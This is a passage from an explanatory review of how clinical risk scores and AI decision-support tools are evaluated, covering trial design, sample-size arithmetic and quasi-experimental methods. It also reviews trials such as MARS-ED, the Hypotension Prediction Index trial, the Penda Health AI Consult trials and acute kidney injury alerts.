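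A trial also has to look for harm. *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to test a sepsis alert on hospital wards and count days without antibiotics, drug-resistant bacteria and *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. False alarms can also harm patients who never trigger an alert, by repeatedly calling their nurse away. If those patients are in the control arm on the same ward, the harm worsens the control arm's results and makes the tool look better than it is.

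A trial that measures process, such as time to antibiotics, needs fewer patients than one that measures deaths, because an alert usually changes process more. Kappen and colleagues suggest measuring process first. If doctors who see the score make the same decisions as those who do not, a large trial of patient outcomes is probably not worth running yet. Even if decisions do change, patients may not benefit. In the Utrecht trial, doctors changed their prescribing but patients were no better off.

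### Whom to randomise

Randomising individual patients needs the smallest trial, but the same nurse or doctor then looks after patients in both arms. Staff may learn from the alerts which signs to look for, then check for them in patients whose scores they can't see. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the two arms more alike. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, a trial protocol, rejects this design mainly because it could put patients at risk, since a doctor used to seeing alerts might take the absence of one to mean that the patient doesn't have the problem.

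*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, which enrolled patients with kidney injury, tested for contamination in two ways. The alerts' effect did not weaken significantly as hospitals used them for longer or as clinicians saw more of them. This is reassuring about reminders to stop specific drugs, though such tests can easily miss moderate contamination. Staff probably learn more that they can use on other patients from a sepsis alert with a training campaign than from these reminders.

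Randomising clinicians works best when one person is responsible for the whole decision, as an anaesthetist is during an operation. It works badly on a ward where staff change every shift and a patient may see clinicians from both arms in one day. Having few clinicians to randomise also makes chance differences between the groups more likely. In Utrecht, 38% of the patients in the model group were having outpatient surgery, compared with 27% in the control group, because the 79 anaesthetists had different workloads.

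Randomising wards keeps most of a nursing team in one arm, but doctors cover several wards and patients move between them. Randomising hospitals prevents nearly all of this contact between arms, and Janse and colleagues prefer it because staff at the same centre share their experience of a model. However, it requires many hospitals. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomising groups only when necessary, because it is unethical to expose more patients to the risks of research than the question requires. One good reason it accepts is that the intervention is delivered to the whole group. This is true of a sepsis package with a shared huddle and a response team, so it is usually best to randomise wards or hospitals for it. Randomising patients is better suited to an alert that tells one doctor about one patient's drug.

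Trials that randomise groups can also be biased when staff choose which patients to enrol after learning their ward's arm. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that this bias may be worse than the contamination that randomising groups was meant to avoid. A trial that automatically includes everyone admitted to the ward does not have this problem.

### How many patients it takes

The number of patients depends on how many would die without the tool and how small an improvement the researchers want to be able to detect. If *p*₁ is mortality in the control arm and *p*₂ is mortality with the tool, the number needed in each arm is approximately:

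*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, a 5% chance of a false positive. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that if the tool really does reduce mortality from *p*₁ to *p*₂, four trials in five would detect it. For a fall from 20% to 18%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,000

This trial needs about 6,000 patients per arm, or 12,000 in total, if it randomises them individually.

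Randomising hospitals takes more, because patients in the same hospital share its staff, equipment and habits. A second patient from one hospital tells researchers less than a patient from somewhere new. The intracluster correlation coefficient, ρ, measures this as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation* gives the usual correction, called the design effect, for clusters with an average of *m* patients:

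design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 200 patients per cluster and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99. This roughly triples the required sample, to about 18,000 patients per arm from 90 clusters. With a correlation of 0.02, the trial would need about 30,000 patients per arm. Both correlations are realistic for intensive care. Hughes-Gooding, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size requirements and intra-cluster correlations for stepped wedge cluster randomised trials*, found correlations of 0.008 to 0.022 for deaths in Australian and New Zealand units.

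Recruiting more patients at each hospital soon stops helping. With 2,000 patients per hospital instead of 200, the trial would need about 127,000 patients per arm, but the number of hospitals would fall only from 90 to about 63. It could not fall below about 60, however many patients each hospital recruited. Running a trial of a score for longer in two or three large hospitals therefore can't make up for having so few hospitals.

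The design effect also determines how much contamination would make a cluster trial the smaller option. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that typically around one in eight control patients in trials of complex mental health treatments had received the treatment being tested. If one in eight control patients got the full benefit of a sepsis alert, the measured fall in mortality would be 1.75 points instead of 2, and a trial that randomised patients would need about 31% more of them. A cluster trial would need three times the original number, so on these figures it would be smaller only if contamination exceeded 42%. Adding patients restores the power of the contaminated trial, but it would still underestimate the benefit as 1.75 points. *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, the protocol for a trial on preventing surgical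 infections, uses a compromise in which each hospital gives one kind of care or the other for a whole day. That suits an operation better than sepsis, which can develop over several days.

Trials need to be much larger in wards where few patients die. Throughout the table, the relative reduction in deaths is 10% and the correlation is 0.01.

| Mortality without the tool | Mortality with it | Patients per arm, randomised individually | Patients per arm, in clusters of 200 |
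|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 | 40,000 |
| 3% | 2.7% | 48,000 | 144,000 |

Preventing one in ten deaths lowers mortality by 2 percentage points in the first row but by only 0.3 in the last. The formula divides by the square of this difference, so the last row requires more patients, even though outcomes vary less when deaths are rare.

Researchers can keep a trial on such wards to a manageable size by assuming a larger benefit. Arabi and colleagues planned for 65,250 patients on wards where 3.13% died, to detect a fall to 2.46%. To expect that fall, they had to assume that earlier treatment would halve deaths among patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, which is optimistic because the evidence on timing is weak.

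A smaller benefit may be impossible to detect. In the worked example from the previous section, the score lowered mortality among patients with sepsis only from 25% to 24.7%. To detect that difference, a trial would need about 325,000 patients with sepsis in each arm, even if it randomised them individually. A trial of ordinary size that finds no difference in deaths therefore does not rule out a benefit this small. Researchers who expect such a benefit can test whether the alert speeds up treatment and combine the result with separate evidence on the benefit of faster treatment. Kappen and colleagues accept this approach when resources are short, but warn that effects on patients cannot always be predicted from changes in care.

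They also recommend making this estimate before any large trial. A model that has little chance of helping, even on favourable assumptions about how staff respond and how well treatment works, is not worth years of testing.

### Introducing the tool in steps

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the tool and switches it on at a randomly assigned time. This design suits a health system that already plans to install the tool everywhere. It also lets researchers compare each hospital before and after the switch, which reduces the effect of permanent differences between hospitals.

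Hughes-Gooding and colleagues worked out an example of a 22-month trial in 50 intensive care units, with another five units switching every two months. It includes patients who need a ventilator after an unplanned admission, 23% of whom die in hospital within 90 days. With 45 such patients per unit in each of the 11 periods, or 24,750 in total, the trial would have 82% power to detect a fall of 2.7 percentage points in these deaths. A trial that randomised patients individually would need about 7,300 for a similar result. The researchers conclude that a trial as large as their example is practical only if it uses data that hospitals already collect.

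The design has a built-in bias because patients treated with the tool tend to come from later in the trial than those treated without it. Suppose mortality in those 50 units falls steadily from 20% to 18% over the 11 periods because of better ventilators. On average, the patients without the tool come from the fourth period and those with it from the eighth. In a simple comparison, mortality is 19.4% without the tool and 18.6% with it, so a useless score would appear to prevent eight deaths per 1,000 patients.

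Researchers correct for this by estimating the time trend along with the effect of the tool. The standard model is:

outcome = starting level + effect of the period + effect of the tool + effect of the hospital + chance

In most periods, some hospitals have the tool and others do not, so the model can separate the second term from the third. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, give the example of a trial of training for ten midwifery teams, intended to increase the use of a procedure that can bring on labour. After the training, 46.4% of women had the procedure, compared with 44.3% before. The odds ratio was 1.11 in favour of training without adjustment for time, but adjustment reversed the direction of the effect, giving an odds ratio of 0.78. Neither result was statistically significant, so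 the trial doesn't show that training made women less likely to have the procedure, but the apparent benefit could have come from a trend that was already under way. Hemming and colleagues also describe a review of 32 published stepped-wedge trials, of which only 17 had clearly adjusted for time.

The standard model assumes that the time trend is the same in every hospital and that the tool has its full, constant effect from the day it goes live. Neither assumption is certain to hold for an AI alert. Staff may take months to learn to use it, or respond well at first and then start ignoring it. Researchers can let the effect vary over time, but this makes the estimates less precise. When Hemming and colleagues did this, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio halfway through the study ran from 0.21 to 3.49, a range that includes both a large decrease and a large increase in the odds.

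Adjustment also cannot replace randomising the order in which wards start using the tool. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a study whose investigators decided against randomising the wards for ethical and logistical reasons. If managers start with the most enthusiastic wards, those wards may already be improving faster than the rest, and the tool's estimated effect would include some of that improvement.

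### When nobody randomises

Many hospitals install a score without a trial and look for its effect afterwards. The simplest way is to compare outcomes before and after, but anything else that changed over the same period could also explain a difference. The second Utrecht study, in which both prescribing and nausea improved, has this weakness. Of its 42 anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation was probably the cause, because both changes varied with the patient's predicted risk. Janse and colleagues suggest also tracking an outcome that the model shouldn't affect but other changes would. If that outcome improves as much as the main one, the model probably wasn't responsible.

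A difference-in-differences study also measures outcomes in hospitals that did not install the score. For example, mortality might fall from 20% to 17% in hospitals that installed it and from 19% to 17.5% in hospitals that did not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting removes the influence of permanent differences between the hospitals and of any change that affected them all equally. The method assumes that, without the score, both groups would have improved by the same amount. This assumption fails if a hospital buys a sepsis model because it has just begun a sepsis campaign, since the estimate then includes the campaign's effect.

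Regression discontinuity compares patients just below and just above the score that triggers an alert. If a hospital sends alerts at a score of 65, patients who reach 64.9 and 65.1 are almost equally ill, but only the second group gets the response that an alert triggers. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to the outcomes of those above it. The gap between the lines at 65 estimates the effect of the alert.

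Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients whose risk scores peaked just above and just below an alert threshold on four wards at Stanford Hospital. The score, the Epic Deterioration Index, runs from 0 to 100 and is updated every 15 minutes. When it reached 65, the nurse and doctor got an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. Among these patients, the alert reduced the share who had a cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care or a call to the hospital's rapid response team by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

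Several checks support the result. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, as they might have if staff were influencing them, and patients on either side were similar in age and other illnesses. When the researchers repeated the analysis on scores that staff had never seen, they found no significant jump. But the confidence interval contained zero when they included patients more than 9 points from the threshold. The outcome also includes staff decisions, such as calling for help. A team that has just discussed a patient may see less need to call, so fewer calls need not mean that fewer patients got worse. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, too wide to show whether alerts affected deaths. The result applies only to patients who score around 65. Someone who scores 90 might benefit more from an alert, or be too ill to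 benefit.

The method normally requires the model and the threshold to stay the same, but hospitals update both. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) explain in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* that when a hospital retrains a model on recent patients, those patients' outcomes affect later patients' scores and therefore who gets treated. The standard analysis assumes that one patient's treatment does not influence another's in this way.

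The researchers calculate the score each patient would have received under every version of the model and threshold that the hospital has used, and call these scores counterfactual risks. Two patients with the same set of counterfactual risks are comparable even if they arrived a year apart. If both had a 12% risk, one might have been treated when the threshold was 10%, and the other left untreated after it rose to 15%. The researchers estimate how outcomes vary with these scores, separately for treated and untreated patients, and take the difference between the two estimates at the current threshold.

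The method was tested on simulated heart disease programmes with 3,000 patients each. In one run where only the threshold changed, it estimated the effect of a referral on attendance as 24.0 percentage points, against a true effect of 24.7. It was less accurate when the model itself changed. In one run with repeated recalibration, it estimated 13.2 points when the true effect was 9.0, with a confidence interval from 3.9 to 22.5. Over 2,000 repeats of each scenario, it still had less error than the four alternatives tested. The method requires hospitals to keep every old version of the model, wait before the first update and avoid changing the model too often. It also assumes that staff can't alter the inputs to move a patient across the threshold, and it estimates the effect of being assigned a treatment, whether or not patients receive it.

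All of these methods depend on what the hospital recorded. Yang and colleagues describe three situations. If the hospital has never used the model, researchers can calculate what it would have recommended, but the records contain no examples of doctors responding to it. If the hospital uses the model and logs each use, researchers can separate decisions made with it from those made without it. They still need to know what the doctor intended to tell whether the doctor overruled the recommendation or the patient never received the intended treatment. If the hospital uses the model without logging it, researchers can't separate the two kinds of decision. A patient who got antibiotics after a high score may have got them because of the alert or because the doctor had already decided to give them. If a log records only that an alert appeared on the screen, researchers can't tell whether the doctor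 read it before deciding.

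## Trials in which patients did no better

Some trials of risk scores and AI advisers have reported fewer deaths, but several randomised trials found no significant improvement in patients' outcomes. These trials tested the whole process from prediction to outcome, and most recorded enough to suggest which step failed. In some cases staff saw an accurate score and carried on as before, while in others they changed their treatment or kept better notes but patients fared about the same.

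When a trial finds no significant difference, a narrow confidence interval close to zero is evidence that the tool has little or no effect. If the interval includes a benefit or harm large enough to matter to patients, the result is inconclusive. One trial can produce both kinds of result, because researchers can estimate a tool's effect on a common event much more precisely than its effect on a rare one such as death.

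### Accurate scores that changed nothing

In the MARS-ED trial, doctors in a Dutch emergency department saw an accurate risk score and almost never acted on it. The score, RISKINDEX, uses routine blood tests, age and sex to estimate a patient's risk of death within 31 days. The trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, notes that researchers had rarely evaluated the clinical impact of such models. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) gives the results for 1,303 adults at Maastricht University Medical Center+, randomly assigned to standard care with or without the score. The study team asked doctors in both groups for their own impression of the patient. In the score group, doctors saw the score only after they had finished their assessment and made a preliminary plan.

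RISKINDEX predicted death at least as well as the doctors did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' answers to questions about concern, severity and surprise. NEWS and two illness-severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.75. But doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each.

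The trial provides strong evidence that the score had almost no effect on treatment plans. It changed one plan in 644, and allowing for chance, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.9%. The result for deaths is inconclusive on its own, because mortality with the score could have been anywhere from about 2.6 percentage points lower to 2.9 points higher. But a score that so rarely changed treatment could hardly have affected deaths. The trial therefore can't show whether patients would have benefited if doctors had acted on the score.

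The score differed from what the doctors expected for about half of patients (higher for 27% and lower for 25%), so they did not ignore it simply because they already knew what it showed. A likelier explanation is that they had already made a plan by the time they saw it. The score also predicts the risk of death, which does not point to any particular treatment. A doctor who learns that a patient is more likely to die this month than expected still doesn't know whether antibiotics, a scan or a talk about the goals of care would help. ReachMD reports that some of the doctors, when asked by researchers, said the score added little.

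REVEAL-HF, a larger trial in patients with heart failure, also showed clinicians an estimated risk of death, here within 12 months, with a colour-coded bar running from very low to very high. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 38.9% of the 1,590 patients in the estimate group died or returned to hospital within a year, compared with 39.3% of the 1,534 in usual care. Because these events were common, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is fairly narrow, from about 3.8 percentage points fewer to 3.0 more. The display is therefore unlikely to have prevented more than one in ten of these events, but the trial can't rule out a reduction of one in twenty, which would still be worth having.

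*Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of a display that uses continuous bedside monitoring to show staff how a patient's risk of imminent events changes over time. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* summarises what appears to be the same trial, with more than 10,400 patient visits. The tool predicted deterioration accurately during the COVID-19 pandemic, although its developers had built it five years earlier, which is good evidence that the predictions held up as patients and treatments changed. But accurate predictions don't show whether patients did better when staff could see the display, so the trial can't be counted as a success or a failure on this evidence.

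### Predicting low blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetists who used the Hypotension Prediction Index did treat patients differently. Edwards Lifesciences, a US company, developed the index as part of its monitoring software. The index analyses the shape of the pressure wave in a patient's arteries and warns of hypotension, a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg, minutes before it happens. Low pressure during surgery can reduce blood flow to the kidneys, and patients who have it are more likely to develop kidney injury afterwards. The hope is that treating patients before their pressure drops will protect their kidneys.

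Early studies reported very high accuracy for the Hypotension Prediction Index. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* cites AUROCs above 0.95 for predictions 5, 10 and 15 minutes ahead. However, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for the manufacturer, acknowledge in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* that the original validation compared selected cases with selected controls and left out a "grey zone" of uncertain data.

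Leaving out uncertain data can make even a crude alarm look perfect. Suppose a patient's pressure is 70, just above the limit of 65, at 100 different moments. It then falls below 65 in 30 cases and recovers in the other 70. An alarm that sounds at 70 would be right 30% of the time. If researchers discard the 70 recoveries as uncertain and take their controls only from periods when pressure was well above the limit, the same alarm seems to be right every time. This selection would also inflate the measured accuracy of an index that mostly reflects the current pressure.

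The anaesthetist can already see the current pressure on a monitor, so the index is only useful if it adds information. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, write that the reliability of the earlier validations is debated and that it is unclear whether a plain pressure threshold could replace the index. A 2024 study by Mulder and colleagues found the index and the threshold equally effective, according to Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*. If that is right, hospitals might get the same warning from an alarm set slightly above 65 mmHg.

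Even so, most of the early evidence suggested that patients treated with the index had less hypotension. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which these patients spent about 10 fewer minutes below 65 mm Hg (95% confidence interval 4 to 16). Their average shortfall below 65 mm Hg over the whole operation was 0.21 mm Hg smaller. This real but small improvement in a surrogate outcome is equivalent, in a 220-minute operation, to sparing the patient 10 minutes at about 60 mm Hg.

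An early trial by Maheshwari and colleagues randomised 214 surgical patients and found no reduction even in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, they thought one reason might be that anaesthetists had not followed the alerts, which may have come too late to act on, had complicated treatment instructions, or simply been ignored.

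Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues then ran a trial large enough to look at patient outcomes. They randomised 958 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed the 917 with complete kidney data. All were having planned abdominal surgery, and all were at least 65 or had serious existing illness. In the index group, a reading above 80 prompted the anaesthetist to check other measurements of blood flow and then give fluid, a drug to raise blood pressure or a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. In the control group, anaesthetists could use any monitoring except the index. The staff who assessed kidney injury did not know which group a patient was in.

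| Outcome | With the index | Standard care | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% | 0.89 (0.54 to 1.49) |
| Any kidney injury within 7 days | 22.2% | 25.6% | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% | 1.08 (0.85 to 1.37) |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.35 (0.36 to 5.10) |

The paper concludes that the index "did not reduce" kidney injury, but the result for the main outcome is inconclusive. The confidence interval includes both a 46% reduction in moderate or severe kidney injury and a 49% increase. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, and the interval only just excludes a halving. A trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to reliably detect an effect the size of the one observed, a fall from 7.0% to 6.1%. The result for all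 complications is more informative because it makes a reduction of more than 15% unlikely.

Anaesthetists did respond to the index. They gave drugs to raise blood pressure or support the heart to 89% of patients in the index group and 77% in the control group, and the median dose of ephedrine, the most common of these drugs, was 30 mg versus 18 mg. But the researchers didn't record how often blood pressure fell or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol. They justified omitting blood pressure by citing the earlier trials that had shown less hypotension. This makes the result hard to interpret. The extra drugs may have prevented little hypotension, prevented it without protecting the kidneys, or helped too little for this trial to detect.

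The researchers suggest that patients may have done no better because every patient got much the same response to an alert when some needed a different one, and because care in the control group was already good. Clinicians monitored how much blood the heart was pumping in nearly half of the control patients, but excluding those patients did not reveal a benefit. The researchers also cite retrospective studies in which liberal use of drugs that raise blood pressure, in place of fluids, was associated with more kidney injury. This seems less likely to explain the result, because both groups received similar amounts of fluid.

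Hypotension may also be the wrong surrogate for kidney injury. Patients whose pressure drops during surgery may be frailer or bleeding more, and they might develop kidney injury even if an anaesthetist kept their pressure up. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues accept that nobody has established whether preventing hypotension improves outcomes. But they also cite INPRESS, a 2017 randomised trial in which tailoring the blood pressure target to each patient reduced organ failure after major surgery. INPRESS did not involve prediction. The choice of target may therefore matter more than a few minutes' warning of a drop below 65 mmHg, but this comparison is tentative because the two trials had different patients and outcomes.

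The trial's setting should have favoured the index. All 28 hospitals already owned the equipment and had trained staff, and anaesthetists knew which group each patient was in. Six of the researchers had received fees from Edwards, although the company had no role in the trial. A hospital buying the index for the first time has little reason to expect better results.

### Better notes in Kenyan clinics

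AI Consult gives clinicians advice instead of a risk score, but it too can help patients only by changing what clinicians do. It uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to check clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years instead of completing a medical degree. As they fill in the record, the software sends each entry to the model and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that the clinician can choose to read, and red marks a possible safety problem that the clinician has to view before continuing.

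*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. The study came from Penda and OpenAI, so both had an interest in the result.

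By the published figures, the tool prevented about 5.5 diagnostic errors per 100 visits, from a baseline of roughly 35, but the same study found no significant difference in how patients felt. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. If a third of visits involve a diagnostic error but only about 4% of patients report no improvement, most of those errors can't have prevented a quick recovery. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up even if the diagnosis is wrong.

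The trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. Its main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

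| | 2025 quality-improvement study | 2026 randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Quality of notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of a better rating for the diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and for the treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |

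Both studies found better notes and no significant difference in patient outcomes, so they agree more than their headlines suggest. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, an announcement from the University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, gives the improvement in decisions in its headline and the result for patients in the text below.

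Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which appears to come from this adjusted figure rather than the raw counts.

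An adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the two groups are spread differently across clinics, as they were here. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. Suppose a tool cuts failures from 3% to 2.4% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. If 80% of patients with the tool attend the first clinic, but only 30% of those without it do, the overall failure rate is 2.1% with the tool and 1.6% without. The adjusted figure is fairer, and the researchers used it for their main analysis, but it depends heavily on the statistical model because there were only 196 failures across 103 clinicians.

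The result is inconclusive because the confidence interval extends from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and describe any true effect as probably modest. It would be modest in absolute terms, but 13 fewer failures would be a large improvement on a control rate of 20 per 1,000.

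Because so few patients had treatment failure, the trial could reliably detect only a halving of it, so the result doesn't show that the tool is useless. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, 14 times as many as the trial enrolled. The tool's supporters can't use the trial to claim a benefit for patients either, and its results make a very large effect on short-term recovery unlikely.

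The researchers also argue that 14 days may have been too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public describes a case outside the trial's results in which an alert led a clinical officer to listen to a four-month-old's heart, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. Missing it might not have caused visible harm within two weeks. The same could be true of high blood pressure, which damages the body over years. But if the tool were preventing that damage, more patients should have been diagnosed or started treatment during the trial, and there was no sign of this. When clinicians had the tool, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients, and 17% of those diagnosed started treatment. Without the tool, the figures were 5.5% and 24%. Neither difference was statistically significant. A longer follow-up might still find benefits for other conditions.

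Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, and the researchers expect them to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions. How much this would help depends on why the tool didn't improve outcomes. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28%. A better model wouldn't help much where clinicians don't follow good advice, though it could explain its advice more persuasively. It could also find problems that GPT-4o missed, which a review of red alerts would not reveal. A trial of a newer model could find a benefit, but this trial gives no reason to assume it would.

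The two studies also deployed the tool differently. Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect on errors grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The randomised trial added no incentives or enforcement, because it was meant to test the tool under ordinary conditions. Its result is therefore a better guide to what happens when a clinic introduces the tool without promoting it. A clinic that actively encourages clinicians to use it might do better.

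Care may not have improved as much as the notes did. The software let clinicians copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record, which could improve a written diagnosis or plan without much effect on what the patient received. The trial's more direct measures of treatment fit this explanation. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly. These comparisons involved only 315 patients, so they can't exclude a moderate improvement.

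A clinic might still want the tool because it could save money. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents. The researchers ran this comparison after the trial and did not include the full cost of the system, so the saving is uncertain.

The trial also does not establish that the tool is safe, although the paper's abstract calls it safe. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. But with no attributed events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. At a network with 1,000 visits a day, that would be more than 200 serious events a year caused by the tool. The paper acknowledges that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. The panel also judged 4% of the red alerts it reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

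### Kidney alerts and the possibility of harm

An alert can also make patients worse off, and the best-known example predates the current generation of AI tools. It concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospitals detect it partly through rising blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Many installed simple rule-based alerts that tell staff when creatinine has risen by a set amount. These alerts do not predict anything, but like AI scores, they depend on staff responding well.

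*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten early non-randomised studies, seven of which found benefits such as fewer deaths, less dialysis or shorter stays. The three earlier randomised trials it describes were less favourable. One, from 2015, found more dialysis among surgical-ward patients in the alert group. In 2021, Wilson and colleagues reported a trial at six US hospitals in which alerts led to more deaths than usual care at the non-teaching hospitals. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* notes that this trial's results varied substantially between hospitals.

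The increase in deaths is worrying but does not prove that the alerts killed patients. It appeared in a subgroup, and when a tool has no effect, testing ten independent subgroups still gives about a 40% chance of at least one significant difference. The trial also had only six hospitals, so some other difference between the teaching and non-teaching ones could be responsible.

An alert like this could plausibly cause harm because staff learn from it that a patient's kidneys are failing, but not why. A dehydrated patient needs more fluid, which could be dangerous for a patient whose kidneys are failing because of a weak heart. A teaching hospital may have more specialists on hand to tell the two apart. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the pattern.

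*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse. With alerts, staff consulted kidney specialists more often, recorded more kidney injury, gave fewer anti-inflammatory drugs that can damage the kidneys and used more dialysis. Some of these changes are clearly desirable, but the increase in dialysis is harder to judge. Dialysis can save lives but also carries risks, and the alerts may have prompted doctors to start it in patients who would have recovered without it.

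The randomised and non-randomised studies probably had different results partly because alerts add milder cases to the record, which lowers average mortality without helping anyone. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study, acknowledges that a higher number of patients who stayed at the mildest stage may have contributed to the fall in deaths. Mortality also fell within each stage, so this may not be the whole explanation, but other changes at the hospital could have caused that fall.

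A hospital that installs an alert therefore risks harming patients as well as wasting time. It also can't rely on average results from other hospitals if its own staffing is very different.

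## Trials and studies that report fewer deaths

Three large randomised trials have reported fewer deaths when staff could see an automated warning. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Taiwan of an alert based on the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. CONCERN tested a score built from nurses' records in two US health systems. SCREEN tested a simple sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals.

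| | ECG alert | CONCERN | SCREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 15,965 patients | About 60,000 admissions | 60,055 admissions |
| What the researchers randomised | Probably patients | 74 hospital units | The start dates of 45 wards |
| Deaths counted | Within 90 days | In hospital | In hospital, up to day 90 |
| Deaths with the tool | 3.6% | 0.55% | 3.2% |
| Deaths without it | 4.3% | 0.95% | 3.1% |
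| Relative effect (95% confidence interval) | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) | Risk of death over 35% lower | Adjusted relative risk 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |

A hazard ratio compares how fast deaths occur in two groups, so 0.83 means a 17% lower death rate. That result barely reached statistical significance. CONCERN's effect is surprisingly large, and SCREEN's appears only after a statistical adjustment.

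### The electrocardiogram alert

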